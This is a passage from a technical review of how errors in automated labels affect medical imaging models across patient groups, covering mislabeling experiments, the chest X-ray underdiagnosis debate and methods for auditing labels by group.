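Where the sources conflict, an auditor can calculate the result under each of them. In the Chicago opioid study, before the researchers adjusted the classifier for the hospital, 37% of its positive labels were correct when judged against the questionnaire. The figure rises to about 44% if the definite and highly probable cases from the chart review also count, and to about 68% if all the probable ones do. Even this wide range rules out a classifier whose positive labels are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The auditor can repeat the calculation for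 each patient group. If a gap between groups keeps its direction under every reasonable reference, the choice of reference probably did not create it. If the direction changes, the answer depends on what counts as a case, which in the opioid study would mean deciding whether to label someone who stopped years ago.

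## Experiments that mislabel one group on purpose

Audits can show that a labeler errs more often for one patient group, but not how those errors affect a model trained on the labels. A model may do worse on older patients because their labels are worse, because their images are harder to read or because the training data included fewer of them, and these problems often occur together. To isolate the effect of label errors, researchers start with labels they assume to be correct and change some of them in one group. They train one model on the changed labels and another on the originals, then test both on unchanged labels. The patients and images are the same, so any difference beyond the usual variation between training runs comes from the changed labels.

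### Mammograms grouped by scanner

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a model to recognize dense breast tissue in 192,090 mammograms from a public Emory University dataset. The dataset grades density from A (mostly fatty) to D (mostly dense), and the team counted C and D as dense. They grouped the images by scanner maker: Hologic (89.0%), GE (8.3%) and Fujifilm (2.7%). A model trained to identify the maker from the image did so perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00.

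In each experiment, the team chose one maker and relabeled 30% of its category C patients as non-dense. They left category D unchanged because borderline cases, such as those in category C, are more likely to be mislabeled in practice. Most dense images are category C, so this changed roughly 28% of the dense labels in the chosen group.

The team then set one decision threshold for all scanners so that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the non-dense images in a validation set (images set aside for tuning the model). They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels that had the same errors as the training labels. The table shows sensitivity on correctly labeled test images, with the false positive rate in brackets.

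| Mislabeled group | Validation labels | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 92.3% (6.9%) | 91.4% (17.0%) | 91.5% (10.0%) |
| Fujifilm | Correct | 75.0% (1.3%) | 90.7% (15.8%) | 91.4% (10.6%) |
| Fujifilm | Mislabeled | 72.8% (1.3%) | 90.4% (15.3%) | 91.0% (10.2%) |
| GE | Correct | 94.1% (9.2%) | 78.0% (8.7%) | 91.4% (10.3%) |
| GE | Mislabeled | 93.1% (7.6%) | 72.6% (6.8%) | 90.1% (8.9%) |
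| Hologic | Correct | 93.8% (6.9%) | 94.3% (22.8%) | 89.8% (9.6%) |
| Hologic | Mislabeled | 84.4% (1.5%) | 82.8% (8.0%) | 51.8% (1.2%) |

When the team mislabeled one of the two small groups, the harm was mostly limited to that group. Sensitivity on Fujifilm images fell by 17 points, while sensitivity on the other two makers' images fell by less than one point each. The test set included about 480 dense Fujifilm images, so the drop is much too large to be due to chance in which images were selected. But the paper gives only one figure per condition, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

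Fujifilm's false positive rate also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, which suggests that the model gave Fujifilm images lower scores in general. If the scores of dense and non-dense images each follow a bell curve with the same spread, the published rates imply that the two averages were 2.9 standard deviations apart both before and after the mislabeling. The model could therefore tell dense from non-dense Fujifilm images about as well as before, and a lower threshold for that scanner would probably recover most of the lost sensitivity. This fits the theory that labels with fixed error rates leave the order of patients within a group unchanged.

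Chest X-ray models show a similar pattern between racial groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 models at two hospitals and found no significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. But with the same threshold for all patients, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. Label errors could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the groups.

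Mislabeling images from Hologic scanners, the majority group, had a different effect. With correct validation labels, sensitivity for Hologic images fell by less than two points, because most of the validation images came from Hologic scanners and the threshold moved down along with their scores. Scores for GE images seem to have fallen less, so more of the non-dense ones ended up above the new threshold. GE's false positive rate rose from 17.0% to 22.8%, even though all of its labels were correct.

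### Why mislabeled validation data moves the threshold

The largest loss in the table occurred when the validation labels for Hologic were wrong too. With the same training labels, Hologic's sensitivity was 89.8% when the validation labels were correct and 51.8% when they were wrong. The counts below are estimates from the published group sizes and rates.

The validation set had about 38,400 images, half of them non-dense. With correct labels, the 10% limit allows about 1,920 false positives among 19,200 non-dense images. Mislabeling the Hologic images moves about 4,600 dense images into the non-dense category. This increases the category to 23,800 images and the limit to 2,380 false positives.

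The team chose the mislabeled patients at random, so their images look like those of other category C patients and get similar scores. At the old threshold, the model would flag about 4,100 of the 4,600, and each would count as a false positive. Together with the 1,920 real false positives, they would make up a quarter of all the images labeled non-dense. To get back to 10%, the threshold has to rise until the model misses about half of the mislabeled dense images, along with about half of the correctly labeled ones. A developer would believe the false positive rate was 10%, but it would actually be about 2%.

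When the team mislabeled Fujifilm images, it added only about 140 dense images to the 19,200 non-dense ones. The threshold hardly changed, and sensitivity for Fujifilm images was 72.8% instead of 75.0%.

Stanley and colleagues also divided the images at random into three equal groups that no model could tell apart, and mislabeled one of them. Sensitivity stayed between 91.0% and 91.2% in all three groups when the validation labels were correct, but fell to about 83% in all three when those labels contained errors. Comparing the groups would not have revealed a problem in either case.

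These experiments cover only missed cases. If a labeler instead marks random healthy patients as positive, a threshold based on the false positive rate should stay about the same, because the healthy patients who remain in the negative group have the same range of scores as before. A threshold based on sensitivity would move. Suppose a developer wants to flag 90% of the patients labeled positive in a validation set, and those patients include 800 true cases and 200 healthy patients. Even if the model flags all 800 true cases, it must also flag 100 healthy patients to reach 900. If those 200 look like any other healthy patients, the model will flag half of all healthy patients.

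### Groups that a model can and cannot tell apart

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) summarizes experiments that Jones and colleagues ran to test their theory of subgroup separability. For each of 11 combinations of a dataset and a patient characteristic, the researchers relabeled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. They trained ten models on the changed labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on unchanged labels. The last column below is calculated from the share of positive cases in each group.

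| Images | Mislabeled group | AUC for recognizing the group | Share of the group's images mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (PAPILA) | Women | 0.64 | 4.8% |
| Skin (HAM10000) | Women | 0.72 | 2.9% |
| Skin (HAM10000) | Age 60 and over | 0.80 | 6.7% |
| Retina (PAPILA) | Age 60 and over | 0.81 | 7.6% |
| Skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | Darker skin | 0.89 | 2.6% |
| Chest (CheXpert) | Age 60 and over | 0.92 | 23.6% |
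| Chest (MIMIC-CXR) | Age 60 and over | 0.93 | 18.7% |
| Chest (CheXpert) | Non-White patients | 0.94 | 22.6% |
| Chest (MIMIC-CXR) | Non-White patients | 0.95 | 15.7% |
| Chest (CheXpert) | Women | 0.98 | 22.8% |
| Chest (MIMIC-CXR) | Women | 0.99 | 16.8% |

Accuracy did not fall significantly in any of the five combinations with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabeled group tended to fall more the easier the group was to recognize, while accuracy for the other group was mostly unaffected. The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy also fell for men, although their labels were correct. Jones and Glocker think the model learned separate patterns for women and men, which left fewer images for learning each one.

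They attribute the lack of harm below 0.9 to the model "sharing the correct mapping" between groups it can't tell apart. In the HAM10000 skin images, for example, relabeling a quarter of the women's positive cases affects only 9% of all positive cases, because the men's labels stay correct. By the theory described earlier, a model that can't recognize sex would apply a cutoff of 0.55 to the true risk, while one trained only on the women's labels would apply 0.67. The model should still miss a few cases near the cutoff in both groups, but too few for these experiments to detect.

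The experiments also show that label errors make a model more likely to use information about the group. Jones and colleagues measured how much of this information the trained models kept in their other layers by retraining only the last layer to recognize the patient's group. The amount rose with separability in models trained on mislabeled data, but the researchers found no significant relationship in models trained on the original labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* reports a related effect in face images. As researchers corrupted the outlines of more of the women's faces, from none to all, the distance between the average women's and men's images in the model's internal features grew from 7.5 to 19.0.

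Separability was not the only difference between the datasets, so an AUC of 0.9 should not be treated as a safe limit. All the combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all those below are skin or retina images, in which disease is much less common. Relabeling 25% of the positive cases therefore changed the labels of 16% to 24% of the chest X-rays in the affected group, but at most 8% of the other images. If a model missed a quarter of the cases among women in HAM10000, its accuracy for women would fall by only about three percentage points, which is hard to detect. The retina dataset has only 420 images, about 84 of them in the test set. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments with different amounts of mislabeling and found a mostly similar ranking of the datasets, but prevalence stayed the same, so these results don't separate its effect from that of separability.

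The mammogram experiments are better evidence that separability matters, because the images and the task were the same throughout. With correct validation labels, mislabeling the recognizable Fujifilm group lowered its sensitivity by 17 points, while mislabeling a random group lowered that group's sensitivity by less than one point. The groups also differed in size, though, and the large Hologic group lost little sensitivity even though it was easy to recognize.

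Another weakness of the chest X-ray experiments is that the "clean" labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are also automated. Jones and colleagues counted patients labeled "No Finding" as healthy, but the radiologist in Zhang and colleagues' study found that label correct for only 64.1% of reports. If that rate applied to all of MIMIC-CXR and every disease label were correct, about 14% of the patients with a reported abnormality would have been labeled healthy before the experiment began. Jones and colleagues acknowledge such errors but expect them to matter less than the ones they added. Because the test labels contain the same errors, the measured loss is probably too small.

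### Sex and age groups with human labels

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using 26,684 chest X-rays that people had annotated for signs of pneumonia. They tested whether an attacker could secretly make a model miss disease in one group, but their method was the same as in the other experiments. For one sex, age group or combination of the two at a time, they relabeled between 5% and 100% of the positive cases as negative in the training and validation data, and left the test labels unchanged.

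The targeted group's miss rate generally rose without a noticeable effect on the model's overall performance. The harm sometimes spread to other groups. Mislabeling patients aged 60 to 80 also raised the miss rate among those aged 40 to 60, probably because the model can't draw a sharp line at 60. The gaps between women and men persisted when Kulkarni and colleagues tested the models on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, though those test labels were automated.

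The harm did not show up in the AUC. After the team relabeled 75% of the positive cases among women, the miss rate for women rose significantly, but the AUC for women did not change significantly. The same was true of patients aged 20 or younger.

Comparing a group with the average can also miss the damage, as it would have for these young patients. With half of their positive cases relabeled, their miss rate was still 4 points below the overall rate. With three-quarters relabeled, it was 5 points above. Neither difference was significant, so an auditor who looked only for gaps would not have noticed that the model had become worse for these patients. Results for the smallest groups were erratic. For example, mislabeling girls and young women seemed to harm boys and young men more.

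### From artificial errors to real ones

The amount of mislabeling in these experiments is realistic for the older labelers in the audits of drug use, two of which missed between a third and a half of the cases in one group. But both labelers also missed some cases in the comparison group, whose labels the experiments leave unchanged. At the same miss rate in the affected group, the experiments therefore create a larger difference between the groups than these labelers did.

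Choosing the mislabeled cases at random simulates errors unrelated to how the image looks well, but it poorly simulates a labeler that tends to miss faint disease. A model can learn from such a labeler to miss faint disease without recognizing the patient's group, so a group with more faint disease could be harmed even when the groups are indistinguishable. The separability experiments would not predict this harm.

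The closest test with real machine errors comes from *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025). The study used breast MRI scans on which both experts and software had outlined the tumors. The software's outlines were worse for younger patients. The researchers trained one model on each set of outlines, with 349 patients in each of three age groups, and scored both models against the experts' outlines.

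| Training outlines | Youngest group | Middle group | Oldest group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Software | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

A score of 1 means perfect overlap with the experts' outlines. Training on the software's outlines lowered all three groups' scores, but the youngest patients' scores fell about twice as much as the others', and the gap grew by 66%.

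The software's errors may not have caused all of this growth. In another experiment, the team replaced expert outlines with the software's only where the two closely matched. The gap barely changed when they did this for the youngest patients (0.042), but rose to 0.057 when they did it for the oldest, whose scores improved. Parikh and colleagues describe the gap as stable, although 0.057 is 43% larger than the original. If swapping nearly identical outlines can change the gap that much, part of the increase to 0.066 may also be due to chance.

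The software in that study outlined tumors on images, so its errors depended on how the tumors looked. Experiments with labels extracted from text have not answered the same question for patient groups. *GreenRFM* compares image models trained on a language model's labels with models trained on curated ones, to find out whether the automated labels are good enough for training. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* trained models on GPT-4o's labels but none on human labels for comparison, and states that the effect of GPT-4o's errors is therefore unknown. Newer work still commonly uses artificial errors. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, relabeled 20% of the positive cases of fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, without targeting a patient group.

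One obstacle is that some automated labels contain too few positive cases to train on. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists review 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080, but the automated labels marked only 14 of those, mostly because the reports didn't mention the heart. The team therefore couldn't compare a model trained on the automated labels with one trained on the radiologists' labels. Their sample is unusual, since 92% of the studies were labeled "No Finding", compared with about 31% of the MIMIC-CXR images that Jones and colleagues used. Labels for other findings, or from a more typical sample, should include enough positive cases for a comparison.

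Some of the data for such an experiment already exist. The X-rays Kulkarni and colleagues used have human labels and come from ChestX-ray14, which also has automated labels. Researchers could train one model on each set of labels, using the same images, and compare the models' miss rates by sex and age. They would first have to match the label definitions, because the human readers marked any opacity that looked like pneumonia, while the software searched the text of radiology reports for named findings.

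## Trained chest X-ray models: how much of the gap between groups comes from labels

Artificial label errors can make a model worse for one patient group. It is harder to tell whether real errors have done this to chest X-ray models, because the same software usually produces both the training and test labels. Researchers agree that these models' scores differ between groups, but they have disagreed since 2021 about what the differences mean.

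### The claim of underdiagnosis

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained the same type of neural network on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of all three, which had 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They used the threshold with the best F1 for all patients. They compared groups by underdiagnosis rate, the share of images labeled abnormal that the model called "No Finding".

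In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. The pattern was less consistent in the other datasets. In CheXpert, patients aged 20 to 40 had the highest rate, and the rate for women was only slightly higher than for men, according to the supplement to *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the paper by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues. In ChestX-ray14, the rate was highest for men and for patients over 80, but only about 64 of the 6,373 test images came from patients that old.

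Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random error alone could not explain these gaps. Random error should make a model miss more sick patients and also call more healthy patients sick. In the affected groups, the models missed more sick patients but called fewer healthy patients sick, which they considered consistent only with selective underdiagnosis. They suggested that the models were amplifying a bias already in the medical records, because doctors also underdiagnose several of these groups.

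They also warned that nobody had tested how well the labelers worked in different patient groups. They called for careful audits because the labelers could be a large source of bias. Their own definitions added some noise because they treated "uncertain" as negative and counted an image as "No Finding" if it had no positive disease label. A report that mentioned only "possible pneumonia" would therefore count as healthy.

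### Whether the gaps can be interpreted

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied that this design could not show underdiagnosis. They made separate arguments about prevalence and the test labels.

In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 have a "No Finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A model can estimate a patient's age from the image and learn that young patients are more often healthy. In MIMIC-CXR, according to Zhang and colleagues, 63% of images of patients aged 18 to 40 are labeled "No Finding", compared with 23% of images of patients over 80. If an image fits a healthy patient and a sick one equally well, a well-calibrated model would give a 63% probability of "No Finding" for a young patient and 23% for an old one. With a threshold of 50%, it would classify the young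 patient as healthy and the old one as sick. Over many such images, it would miss a larger share of sick patients among the young than among the old, and raise fewer false alarms about healthy ones. The apparent selective underdiagnosis can therefore arise even if every label is correct.

The gap can still harm patients, even though this explains it. The 2021 paper argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because patients the model misses are at a disadvantage whatever the reason.

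Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the training and test labels contain the same kinds of errors. Anyone who interprets a gap between groups as underdiagnosis has to assume that the test labels are mostly right in every group. If they are, the training labels are mostly right too, and the model can't have learned to underdiagnose from them.

This is a good argument against the claim that the models learned a bias from the records, but a weaker one for dismissing the gaps as uninformative. A model trained and tested on correct labels can still miss more cases in one group, as the prevalence example shows. Shared errors also don't always hide a gap. If a labeler misses a random share of a group's cases, a test on its labels can still measure the model's sensitivity correctly.

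Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker also pointed to the labeler's low F1 for "No Finding", but did not estimate how much of the gap it could explain. The table below gives a rough estimate. It assumes that the model makes no mistakes and that the labeler is equally accurate in every group, with the sensitivity (86.7%) and specificity (93.6%) that Johnson and colleagues measured for "No Finding". The groups differ only in the share of their MIMIC-CXR images with that label, which comes from Zhang and colleagues' data.

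| Group | Labeled "No Finding" | Apparent underdiagnosis rate | Labeled "No Finding" but called sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18 to 40 | 63% | 26% | 3% |
| Over 80 | 23% | 4% | 22% |
| Black patients | 44% | 11% | 8% |
| White patients | 35% | 7% | 12% |
| Women | 43% | 10% | 8% |
| Men | 37% | 8% | 11% |

A perfect model would seem to underdiagnose young patients, Black patients and women, and to raise fewer false alarms about them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported differences in the same directions, so their pattern is not evidence of selective underdiagnosis. The size of the effect is uncertain because the labeler's sensitivity was estimated from only 30 normal reports. If it were 95%, the apparent underdiagnosis rate would be 9% for the youngest group and 1% for the oldest. Real models make mistakes, so some of the published gap is probably real, but the test labels can't show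 how much.

A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), raised the problem that patient groups differ in more than one way. The journal published a reply to both letters. Type of insurance, for example, is linked to age. Lotfinia and colleagues found that patients aged 60 or older account for 81% of the X-rays of people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, but only 28% of those of people on Medicaid. Within hospitals, AUC differed significantly by type of insurance in 59 of their 117 models. When they compared only patients in the same age band, it differed significantly in none, although the smaller groups also made differences harder to detect.

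### Race: similar ranking, different error rates

Later studies suggest that the racial gap comes mainly from using one threshold for everyone. At a fixed threshold, Zhang and colleagues' models underdiagnosed Black patients at a higher rate than White patients, but they also correctly classified a larger share of healthy Black patients than of healthy White patients. AUC and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups.

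In the models for individual diseases that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, racial groups likewise differed in false alarms but not in AUC. At the shared threshold, the gap between the groups with the most and fewest false alarms was typically 12 per 100 disease-free X-rays at the Boston hospital and 6 per 100 at Stanford. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, as expected if the models gave it lower scores overall.

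The pattern held in 299 further models, some of which used image encoders (the part of a model that turns an image into numbers) pretrained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group. It even held for an encoder with random weights, so it is unlikely to come from how the encoder learned to represent the images. However, the final step of every model was trained on the datasets' own labels, so these results can't separate real differences in prevalence from label errors.

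The similar AUCs limit how much label errors can contribute. Random errors in the test labels pull the apparent AUC toward 0.5, so if they were much more common for one racial group, that group should have a lower AUC. But at the Boston hospital, a typical statistical test could only have detected AUC differences of about 0.08 or more, so moderate differences in label quality could have gone undetected.

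### Age: the worst labels and the worst predictions

Age is different, because the models also rank older patients less accurately. Zhang and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert to predict "No Finding", pneumothorax or a fracture. For "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, AUC was much lower in older patients with every training method. Patients over 80 also had the least reliable "No Finding" labels in the radiologist's check. Zhang and colleagues suggest that label errors may partly explain the models' poor performance in this group.

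This match is weak evidence. With four age groups, two unrelated rankings would put the same group last a quarter of the time. These rankings are also related, because many things change with age. For example, older patients have more diseases, which can make their reports harder to label and their X-rays harder to interpret. A model could then do worst on the patients with the worst labels even if the labels had no effect on it.

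Label errors could also lower the scores of older patients without making the model any worse for them. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.90 at every age, the labeler is equally accurate at every age, and the two make independent errors. With the labeler's error rates from the table above, the model's apparent AUC would be 0.78 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.80 for those over 80, almost no gap. If the labeler's specificity were 85% instead of 93.6%, the scores would be 0.77 and 0.66, because so few of the oldest patients have normal X-rays that most of their "No Finding" labels would be wrong.

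The lower specificity is probably closer to the truth. At that specificity, about a quarter of all "No Finding" labels would be wrong, and the radiologist judged more than a third of them wrong. An age gap of 11 points could therefore come entirely from errors in the test labels.

Zhang and colleagues also compared nine training methods meant to make models fairer, including some that give extra weight to groups or images on which the model does badly. The simplest, data balancing, shows the model images from smaller groups more often so that every group counts equally in training. No other method did better for the worst-off group. The methods that aimed for equal error rates could achieve them, but only by making the model worse for everyone.

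One would expect this if wrong labels caused the gap, because giving a wrong label more weight does not correct it. But one would also expect it if older patients' X-rays were harder to interpret, so it doesn't favor either explanation.

### Outcomes that need no labeler

A model's predictions can be checked without the labeler by comparing them with events that the hospital records directly. Zhang and colleagues did this with 42,877 MIMIC-CXR images taken during hospital stays. They checked whether the patient survived the stay, whether the stay lasted less than 10 days, and whether it ended within 7 days of the X-ray. If a "No Finding" score means the same thing in two groups, patients with the same score should have similar outcomes.

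The model's calibration did not differ significantly between groups when measured against the automated labels. When measured against deaths, it was also similar for Black and White patients, but patients in the "Other" ethnic category died more often than their scores suggested and were less likely to have a short stay. In the raw data, patients who died account for 9.6% of "Other" images and 7.1% of White patients' images, even though slightly more of the "Other" images were labeled "No Finding" (30% against 29%).

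This could mean that the labeler or the reporting doctors missed more disease in the "Other" group. It could also mean that these patients were sicker in ways that a chest X-ray doesn't show. For instance, the category may include people whose ethnicity nobody recorded because they were too ill to give it.

The method is even less informative about age, because it relies on the assumption that patients with equally healthy X-rays are equally likely to die, which is clearly false for a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old. The oldest patients look much sicker when judged by deaths, since patients who died account for 10.3% of the images in the over-80 group and 3.4% of those in the 18 to 40 group. But they look slightly healthier when judged by length of stay, since 71% of their stays lasted less than 10 days, against 69% for the youngest group, perhaps partly because some of them died early. Neither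 outcome is evidence of whether the labels are wrong.

### Two studies from 2025

Rafferty and Rajan seem to contradict the finding that models do worst on the oldest patients. They tested a model on six labels, including "No Finding", in CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, a Spanish dataset, and reported that it did worst on patients under 40 in all three.

They based this on F1, which tends to be lower in groups with less disease, such as younger patients, even if the model works equally well for them. AUC doesn't have this problem when the labels are correct, so one study could find that models perform worst on younger patients by F1 while another finds that they perform worst on older patients by AUC.

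However, the choice of measure does not explain the disagreement here, because the same age group has both the lowest AUC and the lowest F1 in the study. The table shows the AUC for each age group, with F1 in brackets.

| Dataset | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.60 (0.44) | 0.88 (0.77) | 0.75 (0.56) | Under 40 (19%) |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.85 (0.62) | 0.94 (0.84) | 0.61 (0.47) | 65 and over (12%) |
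| PadChest | 0.68 (0.34) | 0.97 (0.72) | 0.82 (0.70) | Under 40 (6%) |

In ChestX-ray14, the model did worst on the oldest patients by both measures, contrary to the paper's text. In all three datasets, it did worst on the smallest group. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the model had too few examples of these patients to learn from. That is plausible, but scores for small groups are also unreliable. PadChest's test set had about 130 images of patients under 40. The whole PadChest sample included only 48 cases of pneumothorax, so the test set probably had about five across all ages.

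The two studies also tested different patients. Zhang and colleagues used all images, but Rafferty and Rajan used only those taken from back to front, usually with the patient standing. This probably excluded many of the sickest older patients, because hospitals X-ray them in bed.

Rafferty and Rajan also asked two radiologists to review the labels of 120 images each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The radiologists agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels, depending on the radiologist and the dataset. Rafferty and Rajan report these results by finding but not by age, so the results don't show whether the groups with the worst scores also had the worst labels.

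Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, concluded that label noise probably contributes little to the gaps between groups. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between a model's precision and its sensitivity. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap was 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race. To check whether labels were responsible, they measured how often eight radiologists disagreed with the majority on CheXpert's test images. The rates were similar across the groups compared, from 8.7% for Asian patients to 10.0% for older patients.

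The conclusion doesn't follow from these rates. Mottez and colleagues justify the comparison by saying that radiologists generated the training labels, but CheXpert's training labels come from software that extracts them from radiology reports. That software could mislabel older patients' reports twice as often as younger patients', even if radiologists disagreed equally often about the two groups' images. Disagreement rates also don't count any mistake that all eight radiologists made.

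The comparison also gives no separate figure for Black patients, the group that matters most for the largest gap, which is by race. It includes 276 White and 51 Asian patients, but the gap by race is the largest difference between any two of the three groups. Part of that gap may come from the measure itself, which depends on prevalence, as F1 does. For example, 18.3% of the images of Black patients were positive for an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% for White patients.

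Other results in the study suggest that label errors could matter. Mottez and colleagues predicted patients' sex, age and race from the model's internal features, with AUCs of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.77. A model that can recognize a group can learn label errors specific to it, as in the mammogram experiments by Stanley and colleagues.

A gap between groups can remain even with perfect labels and plenty of data, because some groups' X-rays may be harder to classify. Petersen and colleagues describe a study in which a model trained only on women's chest X-rays still did worse on women than on men for some conditions, including pneumothorax, possibly because breast tissue obscures part of the image. This is evidence against another argument by Mottez and colleagues, that models should perform equally well for all groups because there is no evidence that some groups' X-rays are harder to classify.

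### Real and apparent drops in performance

A low score for one group can mean that the model is worse for those patients, or only that their test labels are worse. Which is true depends on whether the label errors are random within the group or follow a pattern the model can learn, a distinction that Petersen and colleagues draw.

They cite the errors that Zhang and colleagues found as an example of mainly random noise. If that is right, the models may work better for patients over 80 than their scores suggest. But these errors are probably not random, because the labeler gives a sick patient "No Finding" only if it misses every abnormality in the report, which is more likely when the report mentions one mild problem than five. The sick patients given this label would then mostly have mild disease, and a model trained on these labels would learn to treat mild disease as normal.

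Random errors in the test labels would make the oldest patients' scores too low, while mistakes that the model shares with the labeler would make them too high. Both effects could occur at once, and it's impossible to tell from the published AUCs which is larger.

### A study that could separate the causes

To measure each effect, researchers would need the automated labels and a more reliable set for the same images. They would train one model on each set and test both models on both sets. The more reliable labels would not depend on the report, and could come from several radiologists with access to the patient's history and CT scans. The table shows invented differences in AUC between younger and older patients, in points.

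| | Tested on automated labels | Tested on reliable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on automated labels | 12 | 7 |
| Trained on reliable labels | 9 | 4 |

Published studies mostly report the number in the top left. In this example, the model trained on automated labels has a true gap of 7 points, so the test labels exaggerate it by 5. Training on reliable labels reduces the true gap to 4, so errors in the training labels account for 3 points. The remaining 4 must have other causes, such as harder images or too few older patients. Researchers could tell these two apart by training on more and more older patients. If the gap keeps shrinking, the model needed more examples, but if it levels off, the images are probably harder to interpret.

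A comparison of labels should use the same images throughout. Petersen and colleagues describe a study of skin disease in which further training on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses greatly reduced the differences in model performance between skin colors. That training gave the models both new images and better labels, so the result doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

The right-hand column also requires enough patients in each group. With 300 sick and 300 healthy patients per age group, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC gap of 6 points. Researchers could start with the top row, which requires reliable labels only for the test images and can use existing models, to find out how much of the published age gap is real. The bottom row is much more expensive because it requires reliable labels for an entire training set.

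## How to audit labels by patient group before using them

Researchers can rarely afford reliable labels for a whole dataset, but they can have people read a sample of the records before using the automated labels. A well-chosen sample shows how often the automated labels are wrong in each patient group, and whether those error rates are low enough for the planned use. The hardest part is usually finding enough true cases in every group.

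### Define the label and choose the groups

Readers can't judge whether a label is right until someone has written down what it means. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a protocol for software that searches health records for a connective tissue disorder, defines its label unusually clearly. A positive label means that a doctor should examine the patient for overly flexible joints, not that the patient has the disorder. The planned performance figures therefore won't show how many flagged patients have it.

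In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026) defined labels for 12 problems common in old age, such as falls and delirium. Their readers also noted whether the text ruled the problem out, placed it in the past, only suspected it, or mentioned it hypothetically, as in "risk of falls". The simplest version of these labels ignores negation, so it counts "She slipped but did not fall" as a mention of falls. A more detailed version counts the same sentence as a negative. A team building a search tool might want the simplest version, but a hospital counting falls needs the more detailed one.

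The definition should also specify the time period. In the Sydney audit, a patient who had ever injected drugs counted as a case, and most of the cases the labeler missed involved past injecting. A hospital interested only in current injecting would need a separate audit.

The researcher should list the groups before seeing any results, starting with those the later analysis will compare. Guellil and colleagues suggest age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, preferred language, disability, living situation and area, because doctors may document the same problem differently depending on any of these. Few audits can include enough cases for all of them, so it helps to choose two or three main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

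### Draw the validation sample

A random sample works poorly when the condition is rare. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, give the example of a disease with a prevalence of 2%, where a random sample of 500 patients would include about 10 cases. If the labeler found nine of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 99.5%. (The upper limit should be 98% by the formula they name.) The labeler could be missing almost no cases or as many as four in ten. If the same sample were split between four age groups, each group would have only two or three cases.

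The estimate of specificity is much more precise, because the other 490 patients don't have the disease. If the labeler were right about 90% of them, the interval would run from about 0.87 to 0.92. But when a disease is this rare, each point of specificity lost adds almost a full point to its apparent prevalence. Across that five-point interval, apparent prevalence would vary by almost five points, more than twice the true prevalence of 2%.

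Sampling each group separately prevents the largest group from making up most of the sample. If a group makes up 3% of patients, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 30 of its members. If 2% of the group has the condition, those 30 would probably include no cases. The researcher can instead draw the same number of records from every group, or more from groups where the condition is rarer.

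Sampling by the machine's label as well lets reviewers find the same number of true cases in far fewer charts than a random sample would require, because true cases are much more common among the records labeled positive. *Performance of an electronic health record-based phenotype algorithm* tested software that finds patients with a drug-resistant staph infection. Reviewers read the charts of 50 apparent cases and 50 apparent controls at one site, and 25 of each at two others. But a sample chosen this way no longer has the same mix of patients as the dataset, so the analysis must correct for the difference.

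The sample should also include many patients, not just many notes, because a labeler may repeat the same error throughout one patient's notes. Guellil and colleagues' 2,040 discharge summaries came from only 200 patients, about ten each. Drawing one note per patient avoids this problem.

### Have people read the records without seeing the labels

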